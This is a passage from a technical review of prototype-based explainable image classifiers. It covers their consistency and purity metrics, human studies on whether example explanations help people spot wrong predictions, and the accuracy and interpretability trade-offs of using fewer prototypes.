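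The benchmark would expose a prototype whose box lies on the bird's head while the match depends on the branch below, but it would miss an artefact inside the box. Because it searches for the most damaging changes, it shows that the surroundings can alter a match but doesn't measure how much they usually do. It also can't be used on ProtoAttend, which draws no box.

### Finding the same part in every photograph

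A prototype that stands for a bird's head should match heads in other photographs too. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, turn this into a consistency score, using a bird dataset in which people have marked the positions of 15 body parts. They centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the place where the prototype responds most strongly, and note which parts fall inside. For prototype $j$, let $a_{ji}$ be the share of test images of its species in which part $i$ is in the box. The prototype counts as consistent if some part is there at least 80 per cent of the time, and the score is the share of the $M$ prototypes that pass:

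$$S_{\text{con}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\big[\max_i a_{ji}\ge 0.8\big]$$

One prototype of the yellow-billed cuckoo matched the head in 97 per cent of images. Another matched the wing in some images and the belly or feet in others, and its box contained no part in more than a third of images.

The stability score measures how often the box contains exactly the same parts when the procedure is repeated with random noise added to the image. The ranges below cover five encoders.

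| Model | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

With every encoder, at least two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes fail the consistency test. Huang and colleagues also found that more accurate models tend to have higher scores, and suggest that interpretability and accuracy go together. *OPAL* (2026) describes a newer prototype model with a consistency of 50.5 and a stability of 75.9. Removing two of the model's components markedly lowered both scores but barely changed its accuracy, which is evidence against relying on this relationship.

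A consistent prototype can still respond to a confounding feature. The box covers about a tenth of a 224-pixel photograph, so a prototype that responds to the branch under a bird's feet could pass as a leg detector, and one that responds to compression artefacts on the head would pass as a head detector. The stability formula also counts a prototype that always lands on empty sky as perfectly stable, because its box contains no parts before or after the noise is added. Readers therefore need to consider the consistency and stability scores together.

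Both scores need images with marked parts, which few datasets have. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts the scores to FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds with exact part positions. Elhadri and colleagues warn that such automated scores don't work well for comparing different models, and that researchers have not agreed on how to judge these explanations.

### Why a viewer can't check a nearest neighbour alone

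A person who sees one prototype must also trust that no other candidate was a better match. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, point out that a viewer can't verify this without access to the whole set of prototypes. A resemblance between two photographs of leopards doesn't show that the second was the nearest of thousands. With ProtoAttend, even seeing all 32,768 candidate photographs would not be enough, because the ranking depends on learned scores that nobody can work out from the pictures.

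Dasgupta and colleagues suggest claiming that the prototype applies to every input within a fixed distance of it. This claim is easier to check because a viewer needs only the input's distance and the limit. Similarly, ProtoAttend could show the raw score next to the weight, which could reveal when a lone prototype with a weight of 1 is a poor match.

They also propose two measures of faithfulness. The first, consistency, is the chance that two inputs with the same explanation get the same label. Huang and colleagues use the term in a different sense. Suppose a model shows the same photograph of a cow for ten inputs and labels nine of them "cow" and one "horse". Consistency is 0.9 for each input labeled "cow" and 0.1 for the one labeled "horse", which averages 0.82 over the ten inputs. The second, sufficiency, measures how often inputs get the same label if the prototype would apply to them,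 including inputs for which the model showed a different prototype. Sufficiency can be higher or lower than consistency.

A tester can estimate consistency only from inputs that share an explanation, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that verification is impossible if explanations are never reused. Sparsity helps because it makes reuse more likely. With one prototype per decision, ProtoAttend has at most 32,768 different explanations for CIFAR-10. With two, there are about 537 million possible pairs, so few inputs would share one. But high consistency shows only that a prototype goes with a label. If the model shows the cow in the meadow for every photograph with grass and labels them all "cow", its consistency is perfect.

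### Tracing a language model's output to training texts

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends the identical class test to methods that look for the training texts behind a language model's output. The test checks whether the top-ranked training texts come from the same task or source as the test text, or have the same safety label. On the safety labels, the paper's own method, AirRep, did better than a gradient-based method but worse than GTE-Small, a general-purpose program for comparing texts. GTE-Small uses no information about the language model under study, so its success shows that a method can pass a label test without explaining anything about the model.

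Two texts with the same label may also share some words but differ in meaning. Hanawa and colleagues give examples from a small news headline classifier. For an input about people who could not take part in Google's share offering, the cosine of gradients retrieved a headline about a dispute over Google News in China, which shares the company's name but not the subject. Distance in the last layer retrieved one about a European antitrust case against Microsoft. Both retrieved headlines had the right label, "science and technology". A comparison of all layers found a headline about insiders getting rich from the same share offering. To separate wording from meaning, a tester could add a paraphrase of the input and an unrelated text with many of the same words to the training texts, and see which ranks higher.

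Other tests measure whether a training example affected the model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes one that removes the examples with the highest attribution scores, retrains the model and checks whether its prediction becomes wrong. The usual standard is to retrain on many different subsets of the data and compare the results with what the attribution method predicted, which takes a lot of computation. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reduces the number of retrainings by a factor of two to five in tests that include the language model GPT-2. Retraining can show that the meadow photograph influenced the model, but the influence could have come from the grass.

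### Varying the number of prototypes

None of these results shows whether using fewer prototypes makes the examples worse. Several papers vary the number of prototypes but mostly report accuracy. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) finds that adding prototypes lowers accuracy for some similarity measures and makes little difference for others. *What Do You See in Common?* (2024) compares 10, 15 and 20 prototypes for each branch of a tree of bird species, and accuracy stays between 70 and 71 per cent. It also measures how reliably each prototype matches the same body part, but not for these different numbers of prototypes. *Enhancing Interpretability of Vertebrae Fracture Grading using Human-interpretable Prototypes* (2024) tries two to five prototypes per class and finds three the most accurate. It leaves out the case of a single prototype because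 that "severely hurts the interpretability of the model", but it does not measure this effect.

*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) comes closer, reporting consistency and stability for three prototypes per class and larger advantages over other models when there are more prototypes. But its method splits the last layer of an already trained network into parts that add up exactly to the original, so the number of prototypes can't affect the network's decisions or what it learned. All these studies also vary how many prototypes a model stores, whereas Arık and Pfister's footnote is about how many carry the weight in one decision. No published test appears to vary that number and measure whether the examples are of the same finer kind as the input.

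Such a test would be fairly cheap. A researcher would merge the classes of CIFAR-10 into two, train an encoder on the merged labels, and then freeze it. They would train ProtoAttend's remaining layers on top several times, with softmax, with sparsemax, and with sparsemax plus penalties of increasing strength. For each test image $x$ that every version labels correctly, they would add up the weight on prototypes of the same original class:

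$$A(x)=\sum_j p_j\,\mathbf 1\big[s_j=s(x)\big]$$

where $p_j$ is the weight of candidate $j$, and $s$ is the hidden original class. The average of $A$ is comparable between a model that uses 2,000 examples and one that uses a single example, and a model that ignores the finer kinds would score about 20 per cent.

The researcher would also need versions made by multiplying one trained model's scores by larger and larger numbers, which reduces the number of prototypes but keeps the same example in first place. If agreement for the top example fell only in the versions trained with a penalty, the penalty would have made the top example worse. If agreement stayed the same in both kinds of version, the viewer of a sparse explanation would lose only the other examples. About ten repetitions would be sensible, since the CIFAR-10 results of Hanawa and colleagues typically varied by two to four percentage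 points between runs.

Freezing the encoder keeps the comparison controlled but may hide the effect, because a sparse model might go wrong by learning different features, so a second round would train the encoder too. The researcher could also plant an artefact, for example by heavily compressing most of the images in one merged class, in equal proportions across its original classes. They could then count how often a prototype shares the input's compression but not its original class, and check whether this happens more often when the model relies on one example than when it relies on ten.

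## What people conclude when shown one or two examples

Developers can learn about a model from automated tests, but someone reading an explanation sees only an input, a label and perhaps one photograph. In the 2020 journal version of their paper, Arık and Pfister added a small study of how useful people find that photograph. They showed seven raters random test images from the animal collection that includes the leopard, each with the model's predicted label and then one extra image. The raters scored how much the extra image helped to explain the predicted class. Each rater scored 50 to 80 images without knowing the details of the test. The table gives the average scores with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

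| Extra image | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| ProtoAttend's top prototype | 4.33 ± 0.09 |
| Random image of the predicted class | 3.97 ± 0.12 |
| Random image of any class | 1.33 ± 0.09 |

Arık and Pfister take this as an indication that their model picks examples people find very relevant. The top prototype did score higher than a random image of the same class, and the intervals don't overlap. But showing a random image from the predicted class instead of one from any class raised the score by 2.64 points, while showing the model's own choice added only another 0.36. About 88 per cent of the improvement therefore came from showing an animal of the predicted class. The random image from that class almost certainly had no weight in the decision, but the raters still gave it nearly 4 out of 5.

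The scale may hide part of the difference, because a rater who gives a random leopard image a 4 can score a better one only one point higher. The question also favours any image of the right class, since the caption to the results describes the score as how much the image helped people guess the class, and any clear photograph of a leopard does that. The raters did not have to work out what the model had used, so a cow in a meadow, matched because of the grass, would probably have scored well too.

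Arık and Pfister don't give separate scores for wrong predictions, or for decisions that rested on a single prototype.

### How people fill in the reasoning

Interviews by Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, suggest why an example can persuade people without telling them much. In 2019 the researchers asked 32 people with no technical knowledge of AI about imagined AI tools for estimating house prices, predicting diabetes risk, driving a car and identifying birds. Participants looked at cards that showed 12 kinds of explanation and chose the ones they would want.

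Participants understood similar examples at once, and one compared them to the way humans make decisions. Jin and colleagues observe that the examples revealed little about how the AI had reached its decision, so participants made up a process of their own by comparing the cases. One participant read about a person with a similar background who had developed diabetes, and reported trusting the prediction "on an emotional level". Another thought of the examples as a kind of proof.

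The cards were mock-ups that the researchers filled in by hand. No trained model chose the examples, so participants must have supplied the reasoning they saw in them.

Some participants were more critical. One wanted to see whether their own answer appeared among the similar examples, to judge whether the AI was completely unreliable or just needed some improvement. This requires showing several examples with different labels. Other participants found differing labels confusing, and one complained that the card offered too many choices. Showing a single prototype avoids this confusion but hides any sign that the input resembled two classes.

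### Belief in wrong predictions

The interviews don't show whether people make worse decisions as a result. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this more directly in 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The studies covered two prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two methods that colour the important areas of an image, GradCAM and BagNet. The prototype studies used photographs of birds and hid the species names, so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

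The explanations from both prototype models had to be simplified for participants. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the ten prototypes behind a prediction next to the matching areas of the photograph, without most of the technical detail. ProtoTree takes up to ten steps to reach a decision, which people in a pilot study found overwhelming, so participants judged only the last two.

In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

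| Method | Right predictions that people believed (%) | Wrong predictions that people believed (%) | Correct choice among four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. If half of a model's predictions are wrong, a prediction that people believe after seeing ProtoPNet's explanation has a 58 per cent chance of being right, compared with 50 per cent for a prediction picked at random. With ProtoTree, the chance is 51 per cent.

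Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The study's design fits that reading, since participants saw the model's answer along with the reasons for it. But the study had no group without explanations, because people who saw neither species names nor explanations would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The explanations often failed to stop people from believing a wrong prediction, but without that comparison we can't tell whether they made people believe more wrong predictions. Some participants may have tended to agree with whatever they saw.

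Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matching area of the photograph. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's similarity scores was only 0.06, so people were hardly more likely to see a close resemblance when the model scored a match highly. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, but neither differed significantly from zero (p = 0.49 and 0.12). Those p-values are consistent with only ten data points, so the ProtoPNet figures are weak evidence either way.

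When Kim and colleagues asked participants about a simple decision tree, 86.5 per cent of the answers were right, so confusion about decision trees doesn't seem to explain the poor results with ProtoTree.

People thought they understood the methods better than their results suggested. Across all the studies, they rated their own understanding at 3.7 out of 5 after reading how the method worked and 3.8 after finishing the task. When they learned how well they had done, the rating fell to 3.5. Several wrote that they had expected to do better, and nobody reported the opposite. They also wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

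### Objections to HIVE, and a second study

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, raise several objections to this design:

- It covers only two prototype models and one dataset.
- It asks for ratings on a fine scale, and people may disagree about what each point on the scale means.
- It asks people to judge bird species that they may not know.
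- It uses the models' rectangular boxes, which can include parts of the bird when the match was actually in the background.
- It hides the similarity scores and groups the prototypes by class, although many prototype models compare the prototypes of all classes together.

The third objection is the weakest, because Kim and colleagues chose birds so that participants couldn't answer from their own knowledge. The last two are more serious, and misleading boxes may partly explain the correlation of 0.06.

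Davoodi and colleagues trained six prototype models, and one method that extracts visual concepts without labels, on photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. They outlined the most active area instead of drawing a box around it. Mechanical Turk workers had to pass a qualification test before taking part in any of three experiments. In the first, they saw two prototypes at a time and chose the good ones, meaning those that marked only a relevant part of the subject. In the second, they saw two matches at a time and chose those in which the prototype and the matching area showed the same thing. They could also answer "both" or "none" in these two experiments.

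In the third, people saw the ten most active prototypes for a photograph, each with a class number and a relative score, and guessed which class the model had predicted. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Prototypes judged good (%) | Matches judged similar (%) | Model's decision guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
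| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

No model reached 50 per cent for similarity, which agrees with HIVE even though the display was better. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because people had to choose the closer of two pairs, so a fair match could lose to a very good one. Even so, the gap between the first two columns is large. ProtoTree's prototypes nearly always looked sensible by themselves, but only about a third of its matched pairs looked alike. Someone who sees a clear picture of a bird's head may approve of the explanation without checking whether the picture resembles the input.

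The high figures in the last column don't contradict this, because the class numbers appeared beside the prototypes and a participant could add up the scores for each number while ignoring the pictures. The experiment usefully shows that people can follow the model's arithmetic, but they could do so just as well if every match were confounded.

It also left out photographs for which the ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the model's decision, and for ProtoPool that was most of them. When Davoodi and colleagues kept only ProtoPool's top ten prototypes, 12 per cent of its decisions stayed the same, and keeping 100 of its 202 prototypes raised that to only 39 per cent. Someone shown ten convincing prototypes from such a model would not see most of what determined the label.

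### Catching errors and feeling surer

A study of whether examples help people catch errors needs a group that sees only the prediction. *CoProNN* (2024), which explains decisions with concept-based prototypes, includes one. Participants identified the species in ten images, each shown with a model's suggestion, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Those who also saw explanations accepted 23.5 per cent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 29.3 per cent for those who saw only the suggestions.

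The paper concludes that the explanations enable people to identify wrong predictions, but the difference between the two groups could easily have arisen by chance. The percentages fit groups of 34 and 41 people, which would make the comparison 16 of 68 wrong suggestions against 24 of 82. Across all ten images, the two groups averaged 8.24 and 8.05 correct answers.

Seeing similar cases can also influence how correct people think a model's mistakes are, according to two experiments in *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020). People's trust in the system depended on its error rate, which the experiments varied from 3 to 60 per cent.

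*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) suggests that the choice of examples matters. In the study, 98 native English speakers judged a network's readings of 36 handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the readings were wrong. With each digit, participants saw three training images from the class that the network had predicted. One group saw the digit's nearest neighbours according to the network, and the other saw images that a new method had picked for being typical of the class.

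To find typical images, the method first takes the median of all training images in the predicted class $c$, pixel by pixel, which gives an average-looking digit $P_c$. It then scores each training image $N$ of that class by how far it departs from $P_c$ in the areas that matter most for recognising the class:

$$L=\rho\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert M^i\odot(N-P_c)\rVert_2^2$$

Each mask $M^i$ keeps one important area and blanks out the rest, and $\rho$ is a constant. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation. The input doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects the score only through the label the network gave it.

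| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong readings (out of 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rated correctness of right readings (out of 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Accurate judgements (%) | 65 | 70 |
| Mistaken judgements (%) | 21 | 17 |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

People who saw typical images were better at spotting wrong readings and no worse at accepting right ones. They were also faster. But they did not find the explanations more helpful or report more trust or satisfaction. Ford and Keane think this may be good, because it lowers the risk that people rely too much on a system they don't fully understand. Both groups rated the examples much less helpful for wrong readings (3.1 to 3.3 out of 5) than for right ones (4.3 to 4.4). An example that exposes a mistake may feel unhelpful because it doesn't fit.

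The typical images were further from the input than the nearest neighbours, with an average distance of 6.87 compared with 4.92. A misclassified digit looks out of place beside three typical examples of the wrong class. Its nearest neighbours in that class are more likely to be unusual examples that share its oddities, so they make the mistake look reasonable. ProtoAttend's top prototype could also make a mistake look reasonable, since the model selects it for its match with the input.

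The images that helped people most were not the ones the network treated as most similar. A random image of the predicted class, which Arık and Pfister's raters liked nearly as much as the real prototype, might also help people spot the model's mistakes, though it would reveal nothing about how the model made them. Ford and Keane did not test a group without examples, so their study can't show whether the nearest neighbours helped people at all.

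Le and colleagues found only one study of prototype explanations in which clinicians worked through cases. In it, Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their unaided estimates were off by 23.5 days on average. When they saw the predictions of a model based on ProtoPNet, the error fell to 15.7 days, and adding the explanations did not reduce it significantly further. With ten participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the explanations.

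### Ratings and performance in the newest study

Many researchers still ask people how good an explanation looks. *ProDG* (2026), for example, had participants rate the similarity between a prototype and an input from 1 to 5. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, October 2026) combined such ratings with a task that has a right answer.

Their model describes an image with at most 16 visual concepts, such as a wheel or a bird's head, and assigns each location to exactly one of them. They compared it with PIP-Net and with CFM, a model that learns its concepts from a network trained on images and text. For each concept, 120 participants saw the image patches that matched it most strongly. In half the questions, participants rated how consistently the patches showed the same feature. In the other half, they looked at a new image with four marked regions and picked the one that the model matched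 to the concept. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would be correct at most 25% of the time.

| Photographs | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 65.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Cars | 72.9 | 63.6 | 56.7 |
| Mixed objects and animals | 69.3 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| All | 69.1 | 60.1 | 51.5 |

Overall, participants also rated DisParQ's concepts as the most consistent. But on individual datasets, differences in ratings did not always match differences in prediction accuracy, so ratings alone would have been misleading. On birds, people rated DisParQ significantly higher than PIP-Net, although they predicted the two models' matches about equally well. On the mixed photographs, they gave all three models similarly low ratings, yet predicted DisParQ's matches 16 percentage points more accurately than PIP-Net's.

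The participants didn't judge whether any prediction was right, so the study can't show whether such concepts help people catch errors. Someone who correctly picks the wing knows where the match is, but not which feature produced it. Pardyl and colleagues warn that concepts that look coherent may reflect accidental correlations.

### The number of examples

None of these studies varied the number of examples people saw. Arık and Pfister always added one image. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) also showed one nearest neighbour for each of 24 errors, and varied only whether a box marked the matching area. Ford and Keane showed three images, and Davoodi and colleagues showed ten in their test of the decision process. The tasks differ too much for us to learn the effect of the number of examples by comparing the studies.

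While preparing their experiments, Davoodi and colleagues found that TesNet could sort seven kinds of cats and dogs with about 88 per cent accuracy using one prototype per class, even though the prototypes bore very little resemblance to the areas they matched. The reason they give is that an input only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the other six, however far away that is. Arık and Pfister describe something similar in their footnote, for a different type of model. This too is an observation without measurements. It concerns the number of prototypes the model stores, and nobody tested how people would have reacted to the explanations.

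A direct test would show separate groups the model's top one, three or ten prototypes for the same set of decisions, half of which are wrong. Other groups would see one, three or ten random images from the predicted class, and one group would see only the predictions. The main measure would be how much more often people believe right predictions than wrong ones. In HIVE, that gap was about 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet, and the share of wrong predictions that participants believed had a standard deviation of 36 points. With that much variation, groups of 50 would be too small. Each group would need about 200 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in belief in wrong predictions.

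## What is gained and lost with fewer examples, and the remedies

Nobody has shown that people understand one example better than several, so the case for extreme sparsity depends on how the models perform. The prototype model ProtoSolo supports that case more directly than ProtoAttend, because its designers aimed to use as few prototypes as possible.

### One prototype per class

ProtoPNet adds up ten similarities to score each species. In ProtoSolo, Peng and colleagues also store ten prototypes per class, but they count only the best match:

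$$G_k(x)=\max_{1\le u\le 10} g_{k,u}(x)$$

Here $g_{k,u}(x)$ is the similarity between image $x$ and prototype $u$ of class $k$. The last layer multiplies $G_k$ by a weight to get the score for class $k$. Training pushes the weights between different classes to almost zero, so each class's score depends on its own best prototype. In one example, a photograph of a Laysan albatross has a similarity of 4.99 to the best albatross prototype and 1.92 to the best western gull prototype. The weighted scores are 15.89 and 5.11.

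ProtoSolo also differs from ProtoPNet in what it compares. Its encoder outputs a 7 by 7 grid of cells with 64 numbers in each. ProtoPNet compares one cell at a time, which holds all the features at one place. ProtoSolo takes the same one of the 64 numbers from all 49 cells, which gives a map of where in the photograph one feature occurs. Peng and colleagues chose maps so that a single comparison would draw on the whole image. But the formula allows a prototype to match any of the 64 maps, so it could match a different feature that occurs in the same places. A viewer would see two boxes in similar positions and might wrongly assume that they mark the same feature.

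The table shows the effect on accuracy. The third row is a version of ProtoPNet that counts only the best match. The last row is a version that skips the step of replacing each prototype with the encoding of a real training patch.

| Model | Prototypes stored per class | Prototypes counted per class | Birds (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 10 | 10 | 79.2 | 86.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 1 | 1 | 72.6 | 87.7 |
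| ProtoPNet, best match only | 10 | 1 | 72.4 | 87.4 |
| ProtoSolo | 10 | 1 | 74.9 | 89.5 |
| ProtoPNet without replacement | 10 | 10 | 79.8 | 89.9 |

The first and third rows are the fairest test of sparsity, because they use the same measure of similarity. Counting only the best match lowered accuracy on birds by 6.8 percentage points and raised it on cars by 1.3. Comparing maps then recovered some of the loss on birds.

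Peng and colleagues also compared ProtoSolo with nine other prototype models. It came first on cars, just ahead of ProtoArgNet with 89.3 per cent, but second to last on birds, where ProtoArgNet came first with 85.4 per cent. The win on cars is partly due to an uneven comparison, since ProtoSolo skips the replacement step. It gets 89.1 per cent with that step, and ProtoPNet, which counts ten prototypes per class, does better than ProtoSolo when it skips the step too.

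Peng and colleagues say ProtoSolo has the lowest possible "cognitive complexity", meaning the number of prototypes behind the score of one class. They did not test anyone's understanding. They also count differently for different models. They list PIP-Net with 12 prototypes on birds, but Nauta and colleagues report 12 for all classes together and five for the predicted class. Counted across all classes, ProtoSolo uses 200 prototypes, one for each species. Someone who asks why the model chose the albatross over the gull needs to see at least two of them.

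Peng and colleagues also measured how well the boxes around ProtoSolo's prototypes fit the birds. They define this measure in two ways, as the share of the box that shows the bird and as the share of the bird inside the box. On the first definition, 70 per cent of the prototypes have a box that is more than half bird, while in 11 per cent the bird fills no more than a tenth of the box. That is many poor boxes, given that the researchers had cropped the photographs to the birds. In ProtoSolo, a background prototype that matches best determines the class's score alone, whereas in ProtoPNet, if one of ten prototypes falls on the background, the other nine still contribute.

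### Wrong labels and doubtful cases

Sparsity can also help when many training labels are wrong. Arık and Pfister replaced 40 to 80 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 with random wrong ones. They then compared an ordinary classifier, the same classifier with dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), and ProtoAttend with sparsemax and the sparsity penalty.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary classifier (%) | With dropout (%) | ProtoAttend (%) | Penalty coefficient |
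|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77.47 | 78.99 | 80.04 | 0.0003 |
| 60% | 71.27 | 72.15 | 74.67 | 0.0005 |
| 80% | 57.02 | 56.76 | 60.50 | 0.0015 |

ProtoAttend was the most accurate at every noise level. The best penalty grew with the noise, and at 80 per cent noise it was about 19 times as large as with clean labels. This suggests that sparsity contributed to the result, but Arık and Pfister give no figures for the softmax version, which would have shown how much.

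The paper doesn't describe the prototypes from these runs, and they might have baffled a viewer. The model predicts from a prototype's value, which the encoder calculates from the image, and not from its label. A frog mislabelled "truck" can therefore still help the model recognise a frog. If the model chose prototypes regardless of whether their labels were correct, about four in five would be mislabelled at the highest noise level.

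ProtoAttend's confidence score, the share of the weight on prototypes of the predicted class, gets coarser as the number of prototypes falls. If ten prototypes share the weight equally and seven of them are frogs, a prediction of "frog" scores 0.7. A hospital or company could send every case that scores below 0.8 to a person. With two prototypes weighted 0.6 and 0.4, the score can only be 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1. With one prototype, it can only be 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those values doesn't change which cases go to a person.

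Arık and Pfister acknowledge that fewer prototypes leave less room for this trade-off, and they recommend softmax where confidence matters. They also used softmax to detect images unlike the training data, and a CIFAR-10 photograph had about an 84 per cent chance of scoring higher than a photograph of a house number. A developer therefore has to choose between sparsemax, which gives short explanations and resistance to wrong labels, and softmax, which gives better confidence scores.

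The conflict comes partly from weights that must add up to 1. PIP-Net's class scores do not have to, so all of them can be low at once. Its version for 37 cat and dog breeds uses only two to five prototypes for the predicted breed, depending on the encoder. When Nauta and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of pet photographs, the model also accepted 0.9 per cent of car photographs and 12.9 per cent of bird photographs.

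### How many prototypes are enough

Nauta and colleagues describe one way a model with too few prototypes could combine different things in a single prototype. In their clip-art example, two children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A model that classifies the children's mood with few prototypes may learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog, because distinguishing them doesn't help it predict the mood.

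To look for this in real models, they measured each bird prototype's purity, meaning how often the same body part appeared in the ten image patches that best matched it. The second column gives the number of prototypes behind one decision, counted across all classes.

| Model | Prototypes per decision | Purity on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 0.43 |
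| ProtoPool | 202 | 0.36 |
| ProtoTree | 8.3 | 0.14 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet encoder | 12 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt encoder | 10 | 0.93 |

Among the first four models, the fewer prototypes a model has, the less pure they are, which fits the example of the sun and the dog. But these models differ in much more than size. ProtoTree's measured purity may also be too low, because its standard display often marks the wrong place, and a misplaced patch can miss the body part that produced the match. PIP-Net has few prototypes and they are pure, so the number alone doesn't determine purity.

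*OPAL* gives a cleaner comparison because it varies only the number of prototypes per class, all of which count towards the class's score. Averaged over five datasets (birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers), accuracy was 87.7 per cent with one prototype, 89.9 with three, 90.3 with five and 89.8 with ten. An ordinary classifier with the same encoder reached 88.8. Most of the gain from one to three came from birds, cars and flowers. On pets, one prototype did as well as three and slightly better than five or ten.

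*OPAL* also compares example explanations by eye. With one, three or five prototypes, the explanations generally marked meaningful parts of the animal or object. With ten, a few marked areas of little relevance, including background. This is some evidence against the idea that a model with one prototype tends to pick a meaningless feature, and it suggests that having too many prototypes can also be a problem. However, the version with five prototypes is the only one for which the paper measures how reliably the prototypes match body parts.

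Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMiX*, describe a classifier with adjustable numbers of neighbours and features. The model first guesses a class from the nearest training image, then selects the $M$ features that reveal most about whether an image belongs to that class. For each feature, it finds the $K$ training images with the most similar values and counts each one as a vote for that image's label. The model predicts the label with the most votes. Sivaprasad and colleagues varied $M$ and $K$ and found a trade-off between accuracy and short explanations.

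In one of their examples, the model correctly recognises a Bombay cat, with seven votes from Bombay cats and one from a boxer dog. The dog shows the viewer that at least one feature was ambiguous. With a single vote, the viewer would have seen either a cat and no sign of doubt, or a dog and a wrong label. Lowering $M$ also keeps the features that best separate the classes, even if they mean nothing to people, which is the risk Arık and Pfister describe in their footnote.

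People's own preferences are even less well documented. Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues (2023) report in *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* that experts in credit loans, in a 2020 study of credit scoring by Demajo, Vella and Dingli, found two prototypes too few and preferred three or four. According to the review, these prototypes represented the dataset as a whole. Someone seeking an overview of many borrowers may well want more examples than someone checking one decision. The preference also doesn't show that the experts judged loans better with four examples than with two.

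Accuracy was highest with three prototypes per class in the study of spinal fractures, four in ADAPT and five in OPAL. These figures come from different tasks and models, and they don't measure how well people understood the explanations. In their review of part-prototype models, Elhadri and colleagues consider the best number unknown.

### A weaker or later penalty

The simplest remedy is to reduce or remove the sparsity penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, that would give viewers about 11 prototypes instead of two, with almost the same accuracy.

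A developer could also start with no penalty and raise it gradually, so that the encoder learns properly before the model has to settle on a few prototypes. Arık and Pfister don't report trying this, but they did gradually change the balance of two other terms during training. Accuracy was about the same as with fixed terms, so such a schedule is at least practical.

Neither change would have made much difference for the leopard, whose model already had a very weak penalty and a fully trained encoder. To spread the weight, a developer would have to shrink the scores. Scores of 1.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give the first candidate all the weight, but halving them gives weights of about 0.72, 0.17 and 0.12. The adjustable version of sparsemax by Laha and colleagues can halve the scores with a setting of −1.

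If the developer makes this change after training, some labels may change, because the model now averages in examples that it previously ignored. If the developer makes it before training, training can cancel it by doubling the numbers in the model's queries, unless the developer also limits their size. The same candidate still ranks first, so the viewer sees more examples, but the top one is no better.

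### Training on two views of the same image

PIP-Net tackles the quality of the prototypes more directly. Before it learns any classes, it trains on pairs of images. The software alters each training image in two different ways, choosing changes after which a person would still consider the two versions similar. The encoder then gives each patch a list of probabilities, one for each possible prototype. If $z'_i$ and $z''_i$ are the lists for patch $i$ in the two versions, and there are $N$ patches, the training loss is

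$$L_A=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big(z'_i\cdot z''_i\big)$$

The dot multiplies the probabilities in matching positions and adds up the products. An invented example with three prototypes shows what this rewards:

| First version | Second version | Sum of products | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.82 | 0.20 |
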